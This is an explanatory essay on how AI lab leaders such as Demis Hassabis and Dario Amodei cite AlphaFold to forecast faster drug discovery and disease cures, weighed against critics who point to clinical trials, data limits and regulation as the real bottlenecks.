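# How AI lab leaders use AlphaFold to argue that AI will compress biological progress

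## What AlphaFold did, and what AI leaders say it shows

AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it solved this problem, which biologists had worked on for about fifty years, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The heads of AI companies have since used AlphaFold as evidence for much larger forecasts. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says AI could cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months, and that the end of disease may be within reach in a decade or so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects sufficiently powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. Critics, many of them doctors, respond that experiments, clinical trials and regulation determine how fast medicine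 advances, and that better prediction would leave most of those delays unchanged.

### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, including which other molecules can attach to it, so it matters to anyone designing a drug to attach to the protein and change its behaviour. Reading a protein's amino acid sequence is cheap, but finding its shape used to be slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, long the main method, researchers get many copies of the protein to form a crystal, pass X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. A single structure can take years of finicky experiments, according to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. In Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved*, a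 transcript of an interview with Hassabis, the interviewer Cleo Abram puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Scientists had long had a reason to think a computer could skip this work. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in a 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein settles into the shape that minimises its free energy, so its sequence alone should determine its shape. But the number of possible shapes is vast. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate of 10^300 for a typical protein. Checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds. Something in the physics must guide the folding, and a program that learned how it does so could avoid the exhaustive search.

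AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, takes an amino acid sequence and looks up related sequences from other organisms, because positions in the chain that mutate together over evolution often touch each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with built-in physical constraints to predict the coordinates of the atoms. It runs its prediction back through itself several times to refine it, and gives each part of the chain a confidence score. AlphaFold made much laboratory work unnecessary, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimentalists had added over decades to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. PBS News Hour's *Nobel winner on how his work could transform lives* also describes a system that draws on databases of both structures and sequences.

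AlphaFold made its name in a blind contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which John Moult has run every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and teams submit predictions. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its measured position. Hassabis says predictions are useful to experimentalists when their average error is below one ångström, about the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in the 2020 round, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

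DeepMind then ran the system on nearly every protein known to science and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. That is roughly 1,200 predictions for every experimental structure available to train AlphaFold. Each prediction shows a protein's likely shape, with varying confidence. Researchers need other evidence to establish what the protein does in a living cell, or whether interfering with it would help a patient. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules used in most pills.

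### From a protein to an approved drug

A new drug passes through these steps:

1. **Choosing a target.** Researchers pick a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe drives the disease.
2. **Discovery and design.** Chemists look for a compound that binds the target, then alter it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and shows no obvious toxicity. *This is the step AlphaFold touches most directly.* AlphaFold 2 supplies the shape of the target, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how a candidate compound would sit on it.
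3. **Preclinical testing.** The developer tries the compound in cells and animals.
4. **Clinical trials.** Phase I, in a small group of people, mainly checks safety. Phase II looks for first signs of benefit. Phase III seeks proof in large groups, judged by an endpoint, the outcome the trial measures, such as survival.
5. **Regulatory review.** An agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration weighs the evidence and decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

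"Drug discovery" normally means the first two steps, while "drug development" can mean the later ones or the whole path. Some of the claims below don't clearly distinguish the two terms.

### The claims in order

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that "powerful AI" could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He used the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He called the success of AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a DeepMind system for designing proteins, a "proof of principle (albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain)".

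In his Nobel lecture that December, Hassabis called AlphaFold a "proof point" that could usher in an era of "digital biology", and explained why he expects the success to repeat. He said a problem suits AI when it has an enormous space of possible answers, a clear measure of a good answer, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding fits, and so does the game of Go, which an earlier DeepMind system had mastered. He put the search for the best drug molecule in the same category, and said Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded to build on AlphaFold, aimed to cut drug discovery from years to months. He set no date for this and did not forecast an end to disease. His argument depends mostly on the three criteria, and the second and third look hardest to meet outside protein folding. Drug discovery, for example, has no public archive of 170,000 solved examples showing what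 success in a patient looks like.

By March 2025 the argument had become a direct analogy. The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, published that month, reports Hassabis telling students that a drug takes ten years on average to develop. He asked why the same techniques that had cut the discovery of protein structures from years to minutes and seconds could not cut drug development to months, or one day weeks. He described the database as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year"; 200 million structures at five years of PhD work each would give that figure.

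Hassabis made his boldest claim a month later, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he believes the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He again said that designing a drug could take months or weeks. Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) quotes the passage at greater length. In it, Hassabis uses AlphaFold to answer disbelief, saying that the speed-up sounds incredible, "but that's also what people used to think about protein structures". He hedged heavily, saying that "one day maybe" AI would help cure all diseases and, when the interviewer pressed him, "maybe within the next decade or so".

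In September 2025 he gave a nearer date for the narrower claim about drug discovery. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) quotes him as wanting to see discovery take months "in the next couple of years", or by about the end of 2027. He expressed this as a hope, promised nothing about cures, and did not cite AlphaFold in the forecast itself.

Hassabis was most careful in February 2026. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he called AlphaFold "the proof point that this could be possible" but said that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of drug discovery. Isomorphic therefore had to build further systems of AlphaFold's calibre for the chemistry. He said searching by computer would be hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a laboratory, but human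 trials would still have to follow. The ten years, he explained, cover the whole path from understanding a target to a drug ready for the market, with about one in ten succeeding. His earlier comparison therefore overstates the saving, because the ten years include the trials while the months he hopes for cover only design. Lichtenberg's *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (2026) reports a looser, longer forecast from the same conversation, of a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with medicine changed beyond recognition.

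Others at Google use the same language. James Manyika called AlphaFold the "first proof point" for Hassabis's vision of AI as a tool for science when introducing him in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, drew a more modest lesson in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (April 2026). It argued that AlphaFold had cut a drug team's wait for a protein structure from months to minutes, removing a bottleneck that structural biology had created for neighbouring fields. It cited a 2025 study in which researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at rates 45 to 49 percent higher than comparable peers. If AlphaFold caused that difference, it led its users to do more experiments rather than making experiments unnecessary. OpenAI did not predict when any disease would be cured. It called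 clinical trials "the real bottleneck" and gave only one figure for speeding them up, an estimate from an outside analysis that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20 percent.

In August 2026, a few months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei conceded on X that AI companies, including Anthropic, had yet to deliver on their promises. He called this the fairest complaint against them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reports that, in a post that month, he gave AI five to ten years to help find cures for most of the diseases people suffer from. He now counted those years from the present. On 23 September he repeated the forecast after Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way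 to edit genes, as Mion (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. According to Sina's Chinese-language report *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he thought the goal possible if AI is used at every stage of biomedical research and development. This new condition is about adoption, whereas the one in his essay was about how capable the AI is.

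Amodei made the strongest claim in the roadshow video with which Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November. He said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*. He qualified this with "I think", and added the condition "if we do this right" only in his next sentence, about an "age of miracles". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the same words. The founders' letter to investors made the milder claim that AI would "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially" curing major diseases.

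In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*, Elias Mercer noted that the 2024 essay had made the timeline depend on powerful AI emerging. Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, and that in that case his list of medical advances would arrive 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. The roadshow forecast therefore matches the essay's fastest case, but omits the condition that powerful AI must emerge first.

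Nine days later, Amodei made the claim conditional again. At Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, covered by Singh (2026) in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, he said that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could compress a century of progress into a decade. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) also quotes him conceding that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials "will still take time".

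### Three different forecasts

News coverage tends to run these statements together, but they make three separate predictions.

| Forecast | What must exist at the end | When the clock starts | Who has made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a drug in months | A molecule ready for testing | When the design work begins | Hassabis, 2024 to 2026 |
| Curing most diseases, or the worst of them, in about ten years | Treatments that work in patients and have passed their trials | On the day of the forecast | Hassabis, April 2025; Amodei, August to 10 November 2026 |
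| A century of progress in a decade | What biologists and doctors would otherwise have achieved in 50 to 100 years | When powerful AI arrives | Amodei, October 2024 and 19 November 2026 |

The first prediction could come true and the second still fail, if well-designed molecules are held up by years of trials or don't help patients. The second could also fail while the third holds, if powerful AI arrives late. And a century of progress does not guarantee the end of most disease. The last century brought antibiotics, mass vaccination and the eradication of smallpox, but by OpenAI's figures, noncommunicable conditions such as cancer and heart disease still cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide.

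AlphaFold is much more relevant to some of these forecasts than to others. Hassabis cites it mainly for the first, which it resembles most closely because both tasks involve searching a vast space of molecules. On *60 Minutes* he used the comparison with protein structures to argue that drug design would get faster, and it supported his remark about ending disease only indirectly. Amodei cited AlphaFold in 2024 for the third forecast, with the caveat that it was a narrow tool. His reported statements of 2026 do not cite it. His September forecast accompanied a discovery by Claude, and at the stock market debut he mentioned protein folding as one of several fields in which researchers were finding Claude useful.

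## Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up, and the limits he puts on it

Amodei calls his forecast of a century of biological progress in a decade the "compressed 21st century". He bases it on an estimate of how much biology would gain from extra intelligence, using a method from economics. Economists ask what one more worker or acre of land would add if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence.

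Amodei uses this idea to reject two extreme views. One is that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. The other is that real-world data and social institutions already limit the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. He takes the second view seriously and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising it, though he doubts that either fully holds it.

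### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Growing a cell culture can take days or weeks, an animal experiment months, and a human study years or decades. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, because each builds on the result of the last.
- Need for data. Amodei used to measure proteins in bulk, and he complains that such data don't show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it sat. More thought can't recover what nobody measured.
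- Intrinsic complexity. So many reactions interact in human metabolism that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one. Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 reply to Amodei, gives a starker case. When scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. The legal requirements for clinical trials are the main medical example.
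- Physical laws. Amodei's own examples come from physics and computing, but biologists run into such limits too. Electrons can't pass through a whole cell, so researchers who want to image its interior with an electron microscope first freeze it and shave it to less than 300 nanometres thick.

For biology, he thinks slow experiments, poor data and complexity matter most, with human constraints coming in later, at the trial stage.

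He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, build instruments to collect the missing data, or help simplify the trial system. Only physical laws are absolute, and researchers can sometimes work around even the limits those impose. In expansion microscopy, which McCarty describes, they swell the specimen with a gel until the microscope can resolve its details. Amodei says the key question is how fast such workarounds arrive and in what order, and he tries to answer it in the rest of his biology argument.

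### From one discovery a year to ten

Amodei estimates that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes at a chosen place; optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire; and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He thinks such tools matter so much because they let biologists make progress despite complexity and missing data. He thinks biologists would make these discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

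He gives three reasons. Very few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that success depends more on skill than on a long random search. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. The successful projects were often "scrappy" afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. He adds that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He suspects that hundreds remain to be made.

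The forecast is simple arithmetic. Ten discoveries a year for 5 to 10 years makes 50 to 100 discoveries, which would take 50 to 100 years at the present rate of one a year. But the figure of ten is a guess. Amodei's three reasons suggest that more intelligence would help, perhaps a great deal, but the figure can't be derived from them.

Amodei also infers a tenfold speed-up in biology as a whole from a tenfold increase in major discoveries. If those discoveries accounted for exactly half of progress and the other half continued at its present pace, biology would advance only 5.5 times faster, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei justifies the inference by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. His estimate depends heavily on that claim, which he supports mainly by arguing that clinical trials could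 speed up too.

Amodei argues for a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because experiments take time and some can't start until others have finished, which he calls serial dependence. Ten six-month experiments take five years if each depends on the result of the one before, however clever the experimenter is. But a thousand such chains could run in parallel and all finish in the same five years. These limits set a minimum time without capping how much progress can happen in it, which is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one.

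### Where AlphaFold fits

Amodei brings up AlphaFold just before his tenfold guess. He points out that AlphaFold and AlphaProteo solved important problems much better than people had after decades of careful physics modelling. He offers this as a "proof of principle", though a narrow one. His calculation would be the same without AlphaFold. In a footnote, he lists better tools like AlphaFold among the things powerful AI might invent, so AlphaFold is closer to an example of what that AI would produce than to the AI itself.

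Amodei argues that the tenfold speed-up would come from a "virtual biologist", a powerful AI that does everything a biologist does. He introduces the phrase to answer a common complaint, "garbage in, garbage out", which holds that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve their quality. He replies that powerful AI would design experiments and run them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by instructing people, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new ways of measuring. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means AI as a tool for analysing data.

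AlphaFold, though, is a tool for analysing data. It learned from protein structures that researchers had already measured, and it does not run experiments. It is good evidence that AI can beat experts at a hard biological problem, but much weaker evidence that AI can do the job Amodei's forecast requires.

### Whether AlphaFold is a special case

Jennifer Listgarten, who works on AI and biology at the University of California, Berkeley, made a broader version of this objection a year before Amodei's essay. In *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (2023), Listgarten wrote that protein structure prediction was arguably the only challenge in biology that DeepMind could have tackled successfully, and possibly the only one in all the sciences. Researchers could define the problem precisely in numbers, already had enough data in the Protein Data Bank, and could score the program's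 answers against structures they had held back. Listgarten called this combination "an extremely rare event".

AlphaFold's data alone gave it an enormous advantage. Listgarten cites a conservative estimate that replacing the Protein Data Bank would cost about $20 billion. For the closely related problem of RNA folding, researchers had only 1,663 structures as of 2022, about a hundredth of the number of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 trained on. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) notes that most scientific fields lack comparable data, and *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes AlphaFold's success to a bounded search space and a reliable objective.

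Hassabis would agree with much of this, since his criteria are similar, though they accept an accurate simulator in place of data. He and Listgarten disagree mostly about how many problems meet the criteria. Listgarten accepts that a simulator can help, because it adds knowledge of physics that the AI lacks. But a model that trains on its own output, with no outside check, learns nothing new, and Listgarten compares training this way to a perpetual motion machine.

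William Stafford Noble (2024), in *Response to "The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data"*, agreed that protein folding is an outlier but thought Listgarten too pessimistic about data. He calculated that sequencing the genomes of the whole US population would yield about 9 quadrillion DNA letters, comparable in size to Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. This would provide enough data of one kind, but it would not give an AI a clear right answer to aim at. McCarty observes that biologists can now read DNA far better than they can understand it, and often can't predict which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want. Predictions can also be hard to score, as with the Akt1 mice, where the same deletion killed some animals and left others apparently healthy.

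The idea of a virtual biologist is a fairly good defence of the forecast against these objections. Listgarten concludes that scientists need to "get back to the bench and do more experiments", and Amodei's AI would do those experiments. Both agree that new knowledge must come from new data. But this defence gives up most of the support that AlphaFold seemed to provide. AlphaFold's success is a reason to expect AI to solve other problems that have clean data and a clear score, and biology seems to have few of them. That success is little evidence that an AI could run a research programme or make ten discoveries on the scale of CRISPR a year.

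It also leaves the virtual biologist dependent on lab work, where McCarty sees the main delays. Researchers can't really know whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. They have to clone the DNA and insert it into cells, a step that takes up to a week and that almost every experiment in molecular biology requires. Materials also cost money. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but it hasn't fallen since 2020. In Amodei's analogy, the lab work and materials are the planes, and AI supplies more pilots.

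Robots would help, but perhaps less than hoped. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have to notice an oily film in the dish and recognise that it shouldn't be there. McCarty doesn't reject Amodei's vision, and thinks AI would probably help remove these bottlenecks faster, but, unlike Amodei, wants faster experiments and better measurements first, to supply the data for more capable AI.

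### Testing the three reasons

Amodei's case for high returns to intelligence also has problems, because he looks only at discoveries that succeeded, which makes it easy to mistake hindsight for evidence.

Amodei returned to his favourite example, CRISPR, in a February 2026 New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat (transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*). He said that someone had gone to a lecture on the bacterial immune system and connected it to work on gene therapy, and that the connection "could have been made 30 years ago". This looks wrong. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s, but no experiment showed that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007, so nobody could have given that lecture in 1996. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. Much of the delay therefore came from serial dependence, which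 Amodei thinks affects only a minority of major discoveries. Smarter researchers might still have worked out what the repeats did sooner, so the example still partly supports his argument.

Amodei also says in his essay that mRNA vaccines arrived late partly because the scientific community failed to support promising work. By his classification, this lack of support is a human constraint. More intelligence would help only if it persuaded the sceptics or made their support unnecessary.

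Some scientists may well make several discoveries because they are skilled. But an early success also brings money, good students and the freedom to take risks. Separating these effects would require comparing these scientists with equally able ones who never had a breakthrough. Amodei also told Douthat that people invent these techniques "very much as a matter of serendipity", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier emphasis on skill. If luck matters that much, AI's advantage may come more from millions of copies searching in different places than from how clever each copy is.

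The point about scrappy projects is the most clearly open to survivorship bias, because small projects that fail leave little trace. If biology has many more small projects than large ones, small projects will produce many of the successes even when each has a poor chance. Some of the big advances also came from large efforts. Genome sequencing is on Amodei's list, and the US government began a 15-year plan to map the human genome in 1990. AlphaFold depended on that $20 billion archive.

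The history Amodei cites can't establish a tenfold speed-up, and he partly concedes this by calling the figure a guess and appealing to his general experience as a biologist. The returns to intelligence could still be high. Biology probably contains overlooked connections, and an AI that has read most of the literature should be good at finding them.

### What Amodei said about the limits in 2026

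In the interview with Douthat, Amodei stood by both the forecast and its limits. He now spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence". In chess or Go, he said, extra intelligence keeps helping up to a very high level, but the real world "has a lot of limiters". Researchers have to try things and either comply with the laws on new medicines or change them, so progress, he said, happens at a "finite rate". He also doubted that a single godlike AI would do much better at such problems than 100 million AI systems at the level of human geniuses.

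In Sozai's transcript, Amodei recalls studying proteins in cancer research and feeling that biology was "too complicated for humans", which drew him to AI. In the essay, however, he says that complexity may defeat even powerful AI. Both can be true if some of biology is too complex only for humans and some of it is unpredictable for anyone. The forecast depends on the first kind being much more common, and Amodei offers no way to tell whether it is.

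In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his other name for powerful AI, at 90 percent within ten years. Apart from shocks such as war, his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. He was still "almost certain" of a path, because AI models already transfer skills from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that aren't. But the tenfold speed-up he predicts is in discoveries like CRISPR, so even a small doubt about them matters more than a doubt about coding. Listgarten's objection is similar. AlphaFold's developers could check its answers against measured structures, but nobody has an equivalent check for an idea like CRISPR.

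In spring 2026, Anthropic formed a research group to test whether general AI models could speed up discoveries of this kind, according to its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The enzyme system that Claude found is an early result, but its function is still unknown, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. It is therefore too soon to count the system among the ten discoveries a year.

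## The case that experiments, trials and regulation set the pace

Even if AI made ten major discoveries a year, companies would still have to turn them into medicines and test the medicines on people. Most of the doctors and drug executives who responded to Amodei's November 2026 forecast raised this need for testing. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review called the forecast impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human trials. In *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin (2026) reported the same verdict from Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister.

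Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, gathered more replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Lilly's CEO, Dave Ricks, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest step. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, also called the target impossible. Nicolas Kirchuk, who heads a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s.

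Amodei's decade ends in November 2036, so cures that arrive in the 2030s could still meet his forecast. A drug that needs eight years of trials would make that date if it entered them by late 2028 and worked the first time. But at today's pace, researchers would have to find nearly all the cures within about two years and get them right at the first attempt for the forecast to come true.

The critics have four obstacles in mind: diseases and treatments take time to show their effects, most drug candidates fail in patients, trials are slow to organise, and regulators require particular kinds of evidence. AI could help much more with some of these than with others.

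### An illustrative example

OpenAI puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years and the time from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. It also cites a study covering 2011 to 2020 by BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade group, which found that only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase I reach approval. Trials have also grown longer, averaging 83.1 months in 2008–2013 and 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

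The table uses round numbers close to these for a hypothetical drug that takes 13 years, with five before human testing and eight in the clinic.

| What changes | Time for one drug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 years | About 8 approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
| All 5 years before the clinic disappear | 8 years | 1.6 times as fast |
| The clinic shrinks from 8 years to 1 | 6 years | 2.2 times as fast |
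| Both | 1 year | 13 times as fast |
| Success in trials rises from 7.9 to 40 percent | 13 years | Five times as many approvals, none of them sooner |

If Hassabis's hope of designing drugs in months came true, development would be at most 1.6 times faster, as the second row shows, and somewhat less than that because animal tests would still take time. Developing a single drug ten times faster would also require a much shorter clinical phase. In the last row, patients would get many more new drugs, but each would take as long to develop as before.

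### Effects that take years to appear

In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei speculated that, as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials might take about one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied that month in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argued that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with the time it takes.

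Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test treatments on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict a drug's effect in people unusually well. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of Phase III trials, compared with about 57.8 percent for drugs in general. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, which suggests that good prediction alone is not enough to draw companies into the field.

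Teslo attributes the size, length and cost of Phase III osteoporosis trials to their endpoint. Researchers have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare even among people at high risk and also depend on things like how often someone falls. They therefore enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and spend $500 million to $1 billion. Understanding the drug better wouldn't speed this up, because researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures to occur.

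Amodei answers this better in his 2024 essay than in his remark to Patel. In the essay, he argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug with a large effect would need a much smaller study.

The statistics support him. In a trial with two equal groups, researchers need to observe roughly 31 divided by (ln *r*)² fractures, where *r* is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the existing treatment. This assumes the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 1 percent of patients on the existing treatment break a bone each year. To show that a new drug cuts fractures by a fifth, researchers would need about 630 fractures, which means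 following 14,000 people for five years. If the drug halved fractures, they would need only about 65, and could get them by following 8,700 people for one year.

A one-year trial is conceivable even in osteoporosis, but the drug would have to be much more effective. Being more likely to pass would not be enough, because osteoporosis drugs already pass often and their trials are still enormous. Amodei's argument depends on AI producing drugs with dramatic effects, and AlphaFold's success at predicting structures is little reason to expect that.

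His other example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months to win approval and arguably should have taken about two. The vaccines had a large effect, but they also protected against a disease that people were catching every day. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 170 of roughly 43,000 participants fell ill within a few months, 162 in the placebo group. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so researchers couldn't confirm that even a perfect preventive worked until enough people in the comparison group had developed the disease or regulators had agreed to accept an earlier sign of it. A short trial also can't reveal side effects that appear only after years of use.

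Ageing is the extreme case. Teslo estimates that researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a drug extends life. Amodei largely agrees, and says that progress against ageing may depend most on reliable biomarkers, biological measurements that would show early whether a treatment was working.

### Drugs that fail in patients

Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. In a 2022 column for Chemistry World, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe applied this point to AlphaFold, arguing that a missing protein structure rarely holds up a drug project. Drugs tend to fail in the clinic because researchers chose the wrong target or because the drug turns out to be toxic, and researchers usually can't predict either problem from the target's shape.

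The drug industry's history offers some support. OpenAI's report cites Jack Scannell and colleagues, who coined the term "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards) for the long decline in drug companies' productivity. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Meanwhile, one method of making new compounds improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. AlphaFold could likewise greatly improve an early step but do little for the final output. However, Eroom's law measures drugs per dollar rather than per year, and it can't show how much worse productivity would have been without the new tools.

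Scannell's later work suggests what went wrong. In a 2016 paper, he and Jim Bosley studied predictive validity, which is how well results in a laboratory or animal model match results in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between the two by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. Companies had become much faster at testing compounds, but testing faster helps little if the tests pick the wrong ones.

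This is a serious problem for anyone who expects faster design alone to transform medicine, but it also supports Amodei's argument. He suggests that AI could develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that better predict what a drug will do in people. If Scannell and Bosley are right, even a modest improvement in prediction would be very valuable.

Teslo doubts that AI can predict results in patients with near-certainty without many more human trials. Developers train most AI systems for drug development on data from cells and animals, which reflect human biology imperfectly. The systems would need a lot of data from patients, especially from small early trials in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body. Better AI therefore depends on data that arrive only as fast as people can run trials. Richard Law, one of the critics Marcus quotes, says the necessary data exist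 for less than 1 percent of biology.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, describes a more direct test. Vertex evaluated about 50 AI firms on 10,000 compounds, and none independently produced a viable drug, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. The result is discouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing when the firms did the work or what systems they used. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca, also thinks it is too early to say that AI will cure cancer, because disease and biology are so complex, according to 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026).

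Failure rates can still change a lot. Leiden wrote in Fortune in November 2026 that more than 70 percent of Vertex's drug trials succeed, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the industry. That makes the 40 percent in the example seem more plausible, though the whole industry may find it hard to repeat one company's record.

### The work of running a trial

A trial also involves a lot of ordinary work that takes time even when everyone expects the drug to succeed. Teslo mentions recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites and shipping temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states. Amodei's argument about strong drugs addresses this indirectly, because a smaller trial needs fewer patients and sites, but he doesn't explain in the essay or in his remark to Patel how the rest of the work would fit into a year.

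AI is already useful in drug development. Anthropic's founders told investors that their AI can cut the time to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says the company uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports. Pfizer aims to get twice as many promising drugs through late-stage trials. But Newsroom America quotes Boshoff as saying "This isn't solved in a day by AI", and he calls the progress gradual.

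*How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 review, led by Marc Raynaud, which finds that AI could help researchers recruit participants and decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. According to the review, these tools need validation before anyone can rely on the promised savings.

OpenAI cites an outside estimate of a cut of more than 20 percent in clinical time. A 20 percent cut would shorten the eight years in the example to 6.4 and make the whole path 1.14 times as fast. That would benefit patients, but 6.4 years is still much longer than a one-year trial.

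### Rules that could change without AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its final review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI. Even an instant decision would now save less than one of the 13 years. The rules about what evidence a company must collect, and when it may start collecting it, probably matter more.

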